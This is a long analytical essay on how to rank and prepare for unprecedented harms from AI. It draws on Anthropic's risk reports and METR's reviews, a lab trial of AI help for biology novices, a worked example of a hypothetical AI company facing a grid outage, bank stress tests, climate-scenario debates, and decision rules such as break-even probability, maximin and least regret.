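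In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to some private material and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing made the answers hard to trust. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its overall argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

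METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field, not by Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to take account of Anthropic's planned changes, kept the criticism. So the label was probably right, but the published argument for it was poor. This is hard for an outsider to detect because most people read only the label.

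By the August report, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had begun to score near the maximum on its tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

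METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work by October. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extended well below and well above it.

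People who looked at this evidence reached different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later in November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

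Anthropic's stock market listing may have encouraged it to mention that it had possibly crossed a capability threshold. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive to disclose. A regulator could create a similar incentive by penalising companies more heavily for declaring a crossing late than for declaring one mistakenly.

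Outside review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because the evidence might help competitors. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. An earlier review, of Anthropic's August report, had tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

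### Whether a more capable model does more harm

A capability threshold is useful only if the ability it describes is linked to the harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of that link directly, with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

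Only four people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks with AI, and five (6.6%) did so without it. The difference is not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with so few successes. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with AI making a novice anywhere from one-fifth to nearly three times as likely to finish.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and the 2.5-fold increase that Ostler's limit on risk would allow for a grid attack. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

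It also suggests that exam scores overstate danger. In 2025, models were already passing most of Anthropic's quick biology tests, yet people who used such models in a laboratory still nearly always failed. A threshold based on exam scores alone would have been triggered too early. That error would have been tolerable for Anthropic in May 2025 because the safeguards were affordable, but it would have been very expensive if the threshold had required a long pause.

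The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and several generations have appeared since. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower biological threshold, which covers help with known weapons. Novices may also have become better at using AI.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A trial with novices can't test this, and a trial comparing the model with enough of these specialists would be hard to staff and dangerous to run.

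In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, given that OpenAI had only a few days' notice with Astra.

If a jump does come, the company will probably discover it by testing a finished model, whose weights someone could already steal. The company therefore has to have security ready before training ends, without knowing whether the model will need it.

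## Analysing consequences on the assumption that the event happens

A company that prepares its security before it knows what a new model can do acts as if the model will be dangerous. Conditional scenario analysis applies the same approach to the harm itself. The analyst assumes that the event happens, then compares the damage with and without each safeguard.

If Ostler forecast a national outage, it would estimate the probability, for example a 1% chance by the end of 2028. If it wrote a reasonable worst case, it would claim more loosely that this outage is plausible and that worse ones are too unlikely to plan for. In a conditional scenario, it would claim only that certain losses would follow if the grid failed in a certain way, so ten more years without an outage would not disprove the claim. The same description of an outage could serve all three purposes, so readers easily mistake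 one for another.

### From the event to the loss

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios and advice on using them. Its *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) sets out a sequence of steps that also suits other subjects. Analysts first decide the purpose of the analysis and which risks matter, then design the scenario, trace its economic effects and estimate the financial losses.

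Ostler is deciding whether to help the grid operator pay for backup measures: offline copies of the control software, spare controllers, and crews trained to restart the grid by hand. The assumed event is the week-long national outage in Ostler's register.

When Ostler assumes that the event happens, it must not also assume the outcome of the decision it is trying to make. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, describes how analysts might leave out futures with high emissions because they expect governments to cut emissions, and then conclude from the remaining futures that cuts are unnecessary. Ostler would make the same mistake if it assumed in its scenario that engineers would restart the grid quickly with equipment that nobody has bought yet.

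Next, Ostler traces the outage hour by hour. For instance, many mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery power, so restart crews could lose contact with each other on the first day. A single impact score would not reveal problems like this.

The trace also improves the estimate of the loss. Ostler's register entry put the loss at nearly £30 billion by assuming that half of Britain's output would stop for a full week. But power returns area by area, so the average area is without it for about half the week, which cuts the estimated loss to £14 billion. Ostler assumes that businesses later make up £4 billion of that, leaving £10 billion. With the backup measures, engineers restore power everywhere in just under three days, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of £4 billion. The measures therefore save £6 billion per event.

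These figures don't depend on how likely the outage is, but they do depend on a model of what an outage does, and such models can be wrong. If Ostler's engineers are wrong about the three days, the £6 billion is wrong too. The same is true of climate scenarios. The NGFS's *Statement regarding physical risk estimates* warned users about the retraction of a 2024 paper on which the network had based its estimates of climate damage. *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, by Pui, Werner and colleagues, compared 254 variables across four releases of the scenarios and found that revisions from one release to the next could matter as much as the choice of scenario or model.

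### What a saving of £6 billion per event justifies

The £6 billion saving is enough to compare the backup measures with other safeguards that cost the same and help only after this event. Suppose Ostler could spend the same money on emergency generators that would save £2 billion. If p is the probability of the outage, the expected benefit is p × £6 billion for the backup measures and p × £2 billion for the generators, so the backup measures are worth three times as much whatever p is.

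The measures would save £6 billion if the outage happened, but that figure alone does not show how much is worth spending on them. Ostler's register had two estimates of the chance of the outage over two years, 0.1% and 1.5%, which give expected savings of £6 million and £90 million. If the measures cost £30 million for the same period, they are worth buying only if the higher estimate is right. Ostler could instead calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely the outage must be for the measures to be worth their cost, but it would still need some view on whether the real probability is higher.

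Both of Ostler's estimates are also too low for this purpose, because they cover only attacks that depended on its own model. Restart crews would be just as useful after a storm, an equipment fault or an attack planned without AI, so the relevant probability is that of any national outage the measures would shorten.

A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out the value of prevention. Once Ostler has assumed that the attack succeeded, a safeguard that would have stopped it does not reduce the harm in the analysis. An organisation that used only this kind of analysis would fund restart crews and neglect its own monitoring, much as British officials prepared to cope with pandemic deaths instead of preventing them.

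Ostler can correct this by assuming an earlier event, such as a capable group beginning an attack with the model's help. Ostler's register put the chance that such a group gets into the control systems at 5%, and the chance that the failure then spreads nationwide at 10%. Each attempt therefore has a 0.5% chance of causing a £10 billion loss, an expected loss of £50 million. Monitoring that halved the group's chance of getting in would cut the expected loss by £25 million, and the backup measures would cut it by £30 million. Ostler can now compare prevention with recovery, but the comparison depends on two judged probabilities that it didn't need before. In general, assuming an earlier event lets the analysis compare more safeguards but requires more judgements about likelihood.

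### Safeguards that help in most scenarios

An analyst who studies a single scenario may pick a safeguard that works only there. Ostler therefore adds variations, including two that it set aside when it wrote its reasonable worst case. It can include those two now because it no longer has to claim that they are plausible. The table gives invented but reasonable figures for the loss, in billions of pounds.

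| Assumed event | No new safeguard | Backup measures | Spare transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region fails for two days | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The whole grid fails for up to a week | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| The whole grid fails and restart crews lose all contact | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| The whole grid fails and attackers wreck large transformers | 50 | 44 | 20 |

The backup measures help in every row, though they do little when the crews can't communicate. Ostler can fix that weakness by buying satellite phones, which cost almost nothing by comparison. Spare transformers save £30 billion in the last row and nothing in the others.

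*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes a computerised version of this search. Analysts generate thousands of possible futures, sort them by whether a policy works well or badly in them, and look for cheap ways to protect against the bad ones. They consider probabilities at the end, for the few uncertainties that could change the choice of policy.

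For Ostler, the important uncertainty is whether attackers would destroy transformers. Suppose the two safeguards cost the same, and let q be the share of successful national attacks in which transformers are destroyed. The backup measures save £6 billion either way, while the spares save an average of q × £30 billion, so the spares are better only if q is above 20%. Grid engineers may well have an informed opinion on whether it is, even though nobody knows how often attacks will succeed.

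Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is also subjective, because analysts choose which futures and policies to examine. They suggest that critics ask which plausible futures the analysts left out. A critic might point out, for example, that none of Ostler's scenarios includes an outage in a freezing week in January, when deaths could matter more than lost output.

The last step is to name early signs that one of the scenarios is coming true. If investigators find intruders studying the systems that protect transformers from overload, Ostler should raise its estimate of q and reconsider its decision about the spares. Each sign should trigger an agreed response. Britain's pandemic plans lacked such triggers.

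### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have made conditional analysis a legal requirement. In a *stress test*, a central bank invents a severe recession and estimates how it would change each large bank's *capital ratio*. The ratio is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses, as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Bank of England (2025) described its latest scenario as a coherent "tail risk" and not a forecast. It could assess whether the banks would survive such a recession without stating how likely one was.

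The UK figures in the table come from Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025), and the US figures from the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026).

| | US test, June 2026 | UK test, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment in the scenario | 10% | 8.5% |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 28% |
| Banks' combined capital ratio at the start | 12.8% | 14.5% |
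| Lowest capital ratio in the scenario | 11.2% | 11% |

The 32 American banks would lose nearly $708 billion between them, but every one would stay above the legal minimum ratio of 4.5%. The British banks also passed, and none had to strengthen its capital.

In the US, the test normally determines a bank's *stress capital buffer*, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. Roughly, the buffer equals the fall in the bank's ratio during the scenario plus a year of planned dividends, and it cannot be less than 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9%, and its planned dividends are 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8%, before any surcharge for the largest global banks. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The Bank of England uses its test results less mechanically, as one of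 the things it considers when it sets buffers.

A regulator who turns a scenario into a requirement this way still has to consider likelihood. A harsher recession scenario produces larger buffers, which leave banks less able to lend, so someone has to decide how harsh the scenario should be. The Bank of England asks for a scenario that is "severe but plausible", a plausibility cut-off much like the one in the national risk register. Nuclear regulators face a similar choice when they specify the accidents that a power plant must withstand.

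A change in the scenario can also be mistaken for a change in the banks. The 1.6 percentage point fall in the American capital ratio was smaller than in other recent tests. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed this to higher interest rates in the scenario, not to any improvement in the quality of the banks' loans. The Federal Reserve's breakdown partly supports this, since higher rates raised the banks' projected interest income. But the Federal Reserve also credits the banks' recent performance, and some parts of the scenario were harsher than the year before, with share prices falling 58% instead of 50%.

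In Britain, according to Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST*, the scenario changed partly because temporary relief from an accounting rule was ending. Without the changes, banks would have recognised losses earlier in the test, and their capital requirements would have risen for no good reason. The changes may have been sensible, but they mean the regulator considered the likely capital requirement when it designed the scenario.

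Another problem with the American test is that requirements can jump from year to year. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of results and letting the public comment on its models and scenario design. While it considers the responses, it has frozen the existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not change any bank's requirement.

Even so, stress tests work well without a stated probability, for two reasons that Ostler should consider before copying them. First, capital absorbs losses from any cause, so a bank that prepares for an imaginary property crash is also better prepared for a crisis that nobody imagined. Ostler's restart crews are similarly useful whatever causes an outage, but a filter that blocks questions about one kind of grid controller is not. Second, regulators and banks can compare a scenario with a long history of real recessions, whereas an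 AI-assisted national outage has no comparable history. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, argue that the history of recessions gives people at least an intuitive sense of how severe a financial scenario is, and that climate scenarios lack such a history.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. The scientists who wrote them declined to say how likely any scenario was. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, they called the six main scenarios "equally sound" and said explicitly that this did not mean equally likely.

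The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001, writing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that the first step in combating global warming was to assess how likely it was. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, and Grubler replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one.

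The IPCC (2007) later summarised the two positions. Schneider's side argued that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to limit bias. The other side argued that the uncertainty was too deep to assign probabilities, because scientists disagreed even about which models to use, so any they produced might misrepresent how little they knew.

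Schneider was right about what users would do. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many researchers who needed probabilities got them by counting scenarios, or by treating every level of emissions in the published range as equally likely. Two of the main scenarios had emissions in 2100 of 5.2 and 30 billion tonnes of carbon. Spreading the probability evenly between them gives a 50% chance of more than 17.6 billion tonnes, but that probability comes from the choice of scenarios, not from evidence about emissions.

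That doesn't show that the experts could have done better. One objection to giving scenarios probabilities is that a scenario such as "a more globalised world" has no clear boundary, so nobody can tell what a 20% chance would refer to. Another is that people may read the scenarios and change their behaviour, which would make the probabilities wrong. *Global-Change Scenarios* answers that rough labels such as "more likely" need less precise boundaries, and that readers can react to a scenario whether or not it has a number attached. It finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, and weakest for complex stories. It also finds them more valuable when a scenario has many different users, who can't all question the people who wrote it.

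This seems right. Ostler's managers can ask the engineers about the outage scenario directly, so they may not need a likelihood in the document. If Ostler publishes the scenario, it should add a likelihood, even if it can only write "much less likely than not".

Readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast. In 2003 consultants wrote a scenario for a strategy office in the US defence department, in which sudden climate change led to severe cooling in Europe and 400 million migrants by 2020. They acknowledged that it pushed the boundaries of the plausible. *Global-Change Scenarios* recounts that newspapers then reported it as a suppressed warning, and the office had to explain that it was a speculative study and not US policy. Adding detail makes such a scenario more convincing but less likely, because each added detail must also happen.

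The positions had moved closer by 2004, when Nakicenovic joined Lempert in accepting probabilities for the few uncertainties that could change a decision. But the IPCC's later scenarios caused the same problem. Many people treated one of them, the very high-emissions RCP8.5, as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged readers of Nature to stop treating this worst case as the most likely outcome.

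The climate scientist Michael Mann responded the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), noting that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument. His concern about how people would use the correction is understandable, but it doesn't make a worst case the right baseline. A government that took RCP8.5 as the expected future would overestimate the benefit of almost any climate policy, because it would compare the policy with a future that was unlikely even without it.

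In April 2026 the scientists preparing scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped the highest-emission scenario. They wrote that its emissions had "become implausible", partly because the cost of renewable energy had fallen (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*). President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He was treating a conditional scenario as a forecast, an easier mistake to make because so many others had made it. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the climate and energy modelling group IAMC, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest scenario, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

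The decision also shows that the modellers still relied on likelihood. Calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgement about its probability, and they needed that judgement to decide which scenarios to use computing time on.

### Attaching probabilities to central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) describes its scenarios as illustrating plausible pathways and "not forecasts". A bank can use them to estimate its losses if climate policy changes abruptly, but not to judge whether those losses deserve more attention than the damage from a hotter climate.

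Rebonato and colleagues argue that investors need probabilities, because the value of an asset depends on its expected future income. They used two methods to estimate the probabilities of different levels of government effort to cut emissions. In the first, they started from the carbon taxes that economists recommend and corrected for how far governments have fallen short of such advice in the past. In the second, they assumed that the world is very unlikely to spend a larger share of its income on cutting emissions than it spends on health care, and they used today's carbon prices, rather than economists' advice, as a guide to present policy. They then chose the probability distribution that fit these constraints with the fewest further assumptions.

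The two methods gave similar results. The chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 was never more than a few per cent, median warming was about 2.75°C, and the chance of exceeding 3°C was around 35–40%. If this is roughly right, a bank that gives all its climate scenarios equal weight will focus too much on the cost of very rapid emissions cuts and too little on physical damage.

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because both run their estimates of government policy through the same model of the climate and the economy, and an error in that model would affect both. Still, the assumptions are public, and Rebonato and colleagues report that even halving or nearly doubling the carbon price changed the results fairly little. *A Bespoke, Probabilistic Approach to Climate Scenario Analysis* takes a similar approach, and uses the weighted average of its scenarios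 to look for assets that the market may have mispriced. The probabilities are still judgements, but a critic can change an assumption and see how the results change, which is impossible when each bank chooses its weights privately.

### Five scenarios for AI in 2030

Governments have begun to publish scenarios about AI in the same form. In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI systems become, who controls them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. In one, the release of powerful but unpredictable open-source models leads to serious accidents and misuse. In another, called "AI Disappoints", the technology has advanced only a little since 2023, and many businesses struggle to use it.

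The office presented the five scenarios as plausible futures, not predictions, and did not give their probabilities. Some forecasters now estimate how likely particular harms would be if AI reached a given level of capability, but the office did not do this either. Its approach was reasonable for helping officials test policies against very different futures. A policy that works in all five is attractive however likely each one is, just as Ostler's backup measures are attractive because they help in every row of its table.

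Officials who still give the five scenarios equal attention are giving too much to "AI Disappoints". Businesses may yet struggle to use AI, but models such as Astra are already far more capable than anything available in 2023. The scenario needs rewriting or retiring, as RCP8.5 did, and deciding to do either requires a judgement about likelihood.

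## Ranking harms without likelihoods

An official with five scenarios can test one policy against all of them, but a risk manager with thirty risks in a register and a fixed budget has to rank them. The usual measure is *expected loss*, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. An event with a 2% chance of happening in a year and a cost of £1 billion has an expected loss of £20 million a year. An insurer with thousands of separate risks will pay out close to the sum of their expected losses.

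A single catastrophe doesn't average out, so a manager may reasonably treat one loss of £50 billion as more than 25 times as bad as a loss of £2 billion. The manager would then enter a larger loss in the calculation, but would still need a probability.

To compare two harms, the manager doesn't need an exact probability for each. If the harms have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and losses L₁ and L₂, harm 1 has the higher expected loss whenever

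p₁/p₂ > L₂/L₁.

Ranking harms requires losses measured on a common scale and some idea of how likely the harms are relative to each other. For example, a £10 billion harm outranks a £2 billion harm unless the smaller one is at least five times as likely. Deciding how much to spend on them requires the actual probabilities.

Reducing the biggest harm is not always the best use of extra money, because there may be no good way to reduce it. If a safeguard costs c a year and averts a loss of S each time the event happens, each pound spent on it saves pS/c on average, where p is the annual probability of the event. None of the three methods in the table provides p.

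| Method | What it supplies | What a ranking still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A yes or no for each harm: the model has the dangerous ability or it doesn't | How much damage the ability would do, and how many people would use it |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | The severity of one version of the event | How likely that version is, and how much worse the event could be |
| Conditional scenario analysis | The loss that each safeguard averts per event | How often the event happens |

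Suppose Ostler finds in the same week that its model can guide an attack on a grid and help a novice make a known pathogen, but its engineers can build only one set of safeguards this month. The model has crossed both thresholds, so Ostler has no reason to start with either. Reasonable worst cases would let Ostler compare the severity of the two events, but the UK register can rank its scenarios by more than severity only because officials add a likelihood band to each one. Ostler knows from a conditional analysis that backup measures work better than generators in an outage, but not whether money would do more good if spent on outages or outbreaks.

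### Three harms in no fixed order

Ostler's register lists three severe harms, and experts have given a range of probabilities for each. All the figures are invented. The range for the outage covers every cause, not only attacks.

| Harm | Loss | Yearly probability | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: national power outage | £10 billion | 0.1–2% | £10–200 million |
| B: long failure of Ostler's own service | £2 billion | 1–3% | £20–60 million |
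| C: outbreak of an engineered disease | £50 billion | 0.001–1% | £0.5–500 million |

The order by severity is C, A, B. The ranges allow all six possible orders by expected loss. If the outbreak and the outage are both near the bottom of their ranges, the service failure has the highest expected loss, although it is the least severe of the three.

If each harm is ranked using the midpoint of its probability range, the ranking depends on how the midpoint is calculated. The outbreak's range is 0.001% to 1%. The arithmetic midpoint is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of £250 million and ranks the outbreak first. On the register's matrix, where each step multiplies the probability by about five, the midpoint is about 0.03%, which gives an expected loss of £16 million and ranks the outbreak last.

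Ordinary arithmetic relies on the *principle of insufficient reason*, under which people who lack information treat every possible value as equally likely. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers this essentially arbitrary, because someone with no information has no reason to think the values are equally likely. The two positions for the outbreak support his view.

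### Asking how likely is likely enough

Ostler can get further by turning the question round. Instead of estimating the probability and then deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, it can calculate the *break-even probability*, above which the safeguard is worth buying:

break-even probability = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ loss averted per event.

The idea comes from the study of regulation. US agencies must generally show that the benefits of a rule justify its costs, but sometimes they cannot put a number on the benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that they work out how large the benefits would have to be. Ostler uses the same method to work out how high the probability would have to be.

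The grid operator now quotes £30 million a year for the backup measures, double the earlier price. Ostler could address the other two harms by paying for a standby copy of its service in another data centre, or by helping to fund sewage testing for new pathogens, which would catch an outbreak sooner.

| Safeguard | Cost a year | Loss averted per event | Break-even probability | Experts' range | Average saving per pound |
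|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: backup measures | £30 million | £6 billion | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | £0.20–£4 |
| B: standby copy | £10 million | £1 billion | 1% | 1–3% | £1–£3 |
| C: sewage testing | £25 million | £25 billion | 0.1% | 0.001–1% | £0.01–£10 |

Only the standby copy is worth its cost across the whole range. It breaks even at a probability of 1% and does better at any higher probability. Ranking by severity would have put it last. The backup measures and the sewage testing could each be an excellent purchase or a waste of most of the money.

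The purchase with the lowest break-even probability isn't necessarily the best one. Sewage testing breaks even if the chance of an outbreak is only 0.1%, but Ostler has less reason to think an outbreak is that likely than to think a service failure has a 1% chance.

The calculation gives Ostler's experts a narrower question. They no longer have to place the outage somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, only to judge whether it is above or below 0.5%. A likelihood band can answer that only if the whole band lies on one side of the threshold. A 0.5% chance each year is about a 2.5% chance over five years (1 − 0.995⁵), which is in the middle of the UK register's 1–5% band. If officials put the outage in that band, the backup measures would save somewhere between 40p and £2 for each pound spent, so the question would stay open, whereas any other band would settle it.

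The UK assesses malicious acts over two years, and for these the band boundaries happen to be more useful. The break-even probability for sewage testing over that period is almost exactly 0.2%, which is the boundary between the two lowest bands. The intelligence yardstick doesn't separate those bands, but an official who could tell which one the risk fell in would have Ostler's answer.

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works when uncertainty is *bounded*, which means people know the range of possible values but not where in it the truth lies. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing more. But he accepts that the method cannot help if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, with no probabilities. Ostler's outbreak lies between these cases, since the top of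 its range is 1,000 times the bottom.

Ostler could also wait and gather evidence. US guidance in force until 2023, which Sunstein quotes, told agencies to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs too. If the real chance of an outage is 2% a year, going without the backup measures costs Ostler a net £90 million a year on average. If it is 0.1%, waiting saves Ostler a net £24 million a year on average. A three-month study might well be worth the delay, but waiting for more years without an outage would not be, because another five would barely narrow the range of likelihoods.

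### Worst loss first

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who have no probabilities or don't trust the ones they have. The simplest way to rank harms is to deal with the worst loss first. This is closely related to *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's case for the rule. Gardiner offers a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The second gamble seems obviously right even though nobody knows the odds.

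It seems right because the example meets three conditions set out by John Rawls, another philosopher. The chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about the extra $50 from the riskier option, and could hardly accept its worst outcome, which is death. Ostler's decision meets at best the last condition. Its experts have given probability ranges, and it could spend the £25 million for sewage testing on something else. If the true chance of an outbreak is 0.001%, the testing would save an average of £250,000 a year, or a penny for each pound spent.

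Sunstein argues that people don't need a rule telling them to choose safety when they would give up almost nothing for it. When safety requires large sacrifices, as it usually does when people disagree about policy, they care about what they would give up. Eliminating every worst case associated with AI, for example, would also eliminate very large gains in health and wealth.

Economists have a harsher objection, that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because a person who follows it would give up any gain to avoid the tiniest chance of something worse. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when people know nothing about the odds, since they don't know that the chance is tiny. He accepts a version of the objection when they know that the whole range of probabilities is low, such as 0.02–0.05%. The objection has some force for Ostler's outbreak, but less, because the range there reaches 1%.

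A further weakness is that anyone can change the ranking by imagining something worse. If an official rewrites the power outage scenario to last six months and cost £200 billion, it goes to the top of the list, although nothing in the world has changed. Gardiner guards against this by admitting only "realistic" outcomes, which is another plausibility cut-off. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a probability of sorts.

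The rule's record is also a reason for caution. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

He suggests keeping the rule only for cases where the worst outcome is far worse than the others and avoiding it costs relatively little. This is sensible and requires no probabilities, though people must be able to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. The restricted rule would support sewage testing much more strongly at £1 million a year than at £25 million.

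Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin a blunt tool and sees more promise in a rule that also weighs the best case. The decision-maker scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results, setting the weights according to how pessimistic they want to be. He likes the rule because an elected official would need to consider only the best plausible outcome, the worst plausible outcome, and how much weight to give each.

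In Ostler's case, though, choosing the weight amounts to choosing a probability. A weight of 10% on the top of the outbreak's range and 90% on the bottom gives a probability of about 0.1%, just enough to justify the sewage testing. The result also depends only on the ends of the range. If one expert becomes less certain and raises the upper limit from 1% to 2%, the outbreak counts for almost twice as much, even if everybody's best guess stays the same. The rule does at least give critics a visible number to dispute, which ranking by severity doesn't.

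### Least regret

A planner can instead try to limit *regret*, which in decision theory is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that any available choice would have given. The planner finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option for which it is smallest.

This rule improves on ranking by severity because it takes account of what safeguards can do. A terrible loss that nobody could have reduced causes no regret. But the rule still leaves out likelihood. If Ostler can afford only one of its three safeguards, its largest possible regret is failing to avert £25 billion of losses in an outbreak, so it buys the sewage testing whether the chance of an outbreak is 1% or one in a billion.

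It also has the stranger fault that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose Ostler is preparing for a national outage and doesn't know whether communications will hold. It is choosing between backup measures and emergency generators, which cost the same. Then somebody proposes an emergency radio network for hospitals and water companies, at the same cost. The table gives the savings and the resulting regrets in billions of pounds.

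| Safeguard | Saving if communications hold | Saving if they fail | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup measures | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Generators | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Radio network | 0 | 6 | – | 6 |

When Ostler compares only the backup measures and the generators, it chooses the backup measures. When the radio network is added to the list, it chooses the generators, although it has learned nothing new about either of the first two options. Ostler rejects the network, but including it raises the best possible saving if communications fail, which makes the backup measures look worse. A manager who wanted the generators could therefore get them by proposing the radio network.

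In planning documents, "least regrets" often refers more loosely to steps that would be useful in many different futures. The Royal Academy of Engineering uses it this way, citing the company that ran Britain's electricity system, which tested investments against four scenarios for energy up to 2050. This looser version avoids the problem with the radio network. But the Academy also wants it to balance likely, smaller events against unlikely, larger ones, which requires judging which events are likely.

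### The largest gap in preparedness

The Academy's more developed proposal, from its 2021 review of the UK's method, is to plot impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. Assessors write a range of scenarios for each risk and estimate the damage if nobody acts to reduce it. They look for consequences that many risks share, such as deaths, displaced people and loss of power. Then they assess how well the country could prevent the event, respond to it and recover. Risks with a high impact and low preparedness get attention first, and any risk with some chance of happening qualifies.

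This has several advantages for unprecedented harms. Officials can count restart crews or hospital beds, which they cannot do with a probability. Preparing for a shared consequence, such as a loss of power, helps with every risk that causes it. Risks should also move across the chart as preparations improve, so ministers can see whether their spending has had an effect. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with people from the environment department and the Environment Agency, among others.

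However, a country may be unprepared for an event because the event is extremely unlikely. The rule gives two risks with the same impact and the same preparedness gap the same priority, even if one is a hundred times as likely. It can also take money from risks that organisations handle well because they happen often. Ostler's engineers rehearse for a service failure every month, so Ostler would score well on preparedness for it. The standby copy would then go to the bottom of the list, although it is the only safeguard worth its cost across the whole range.

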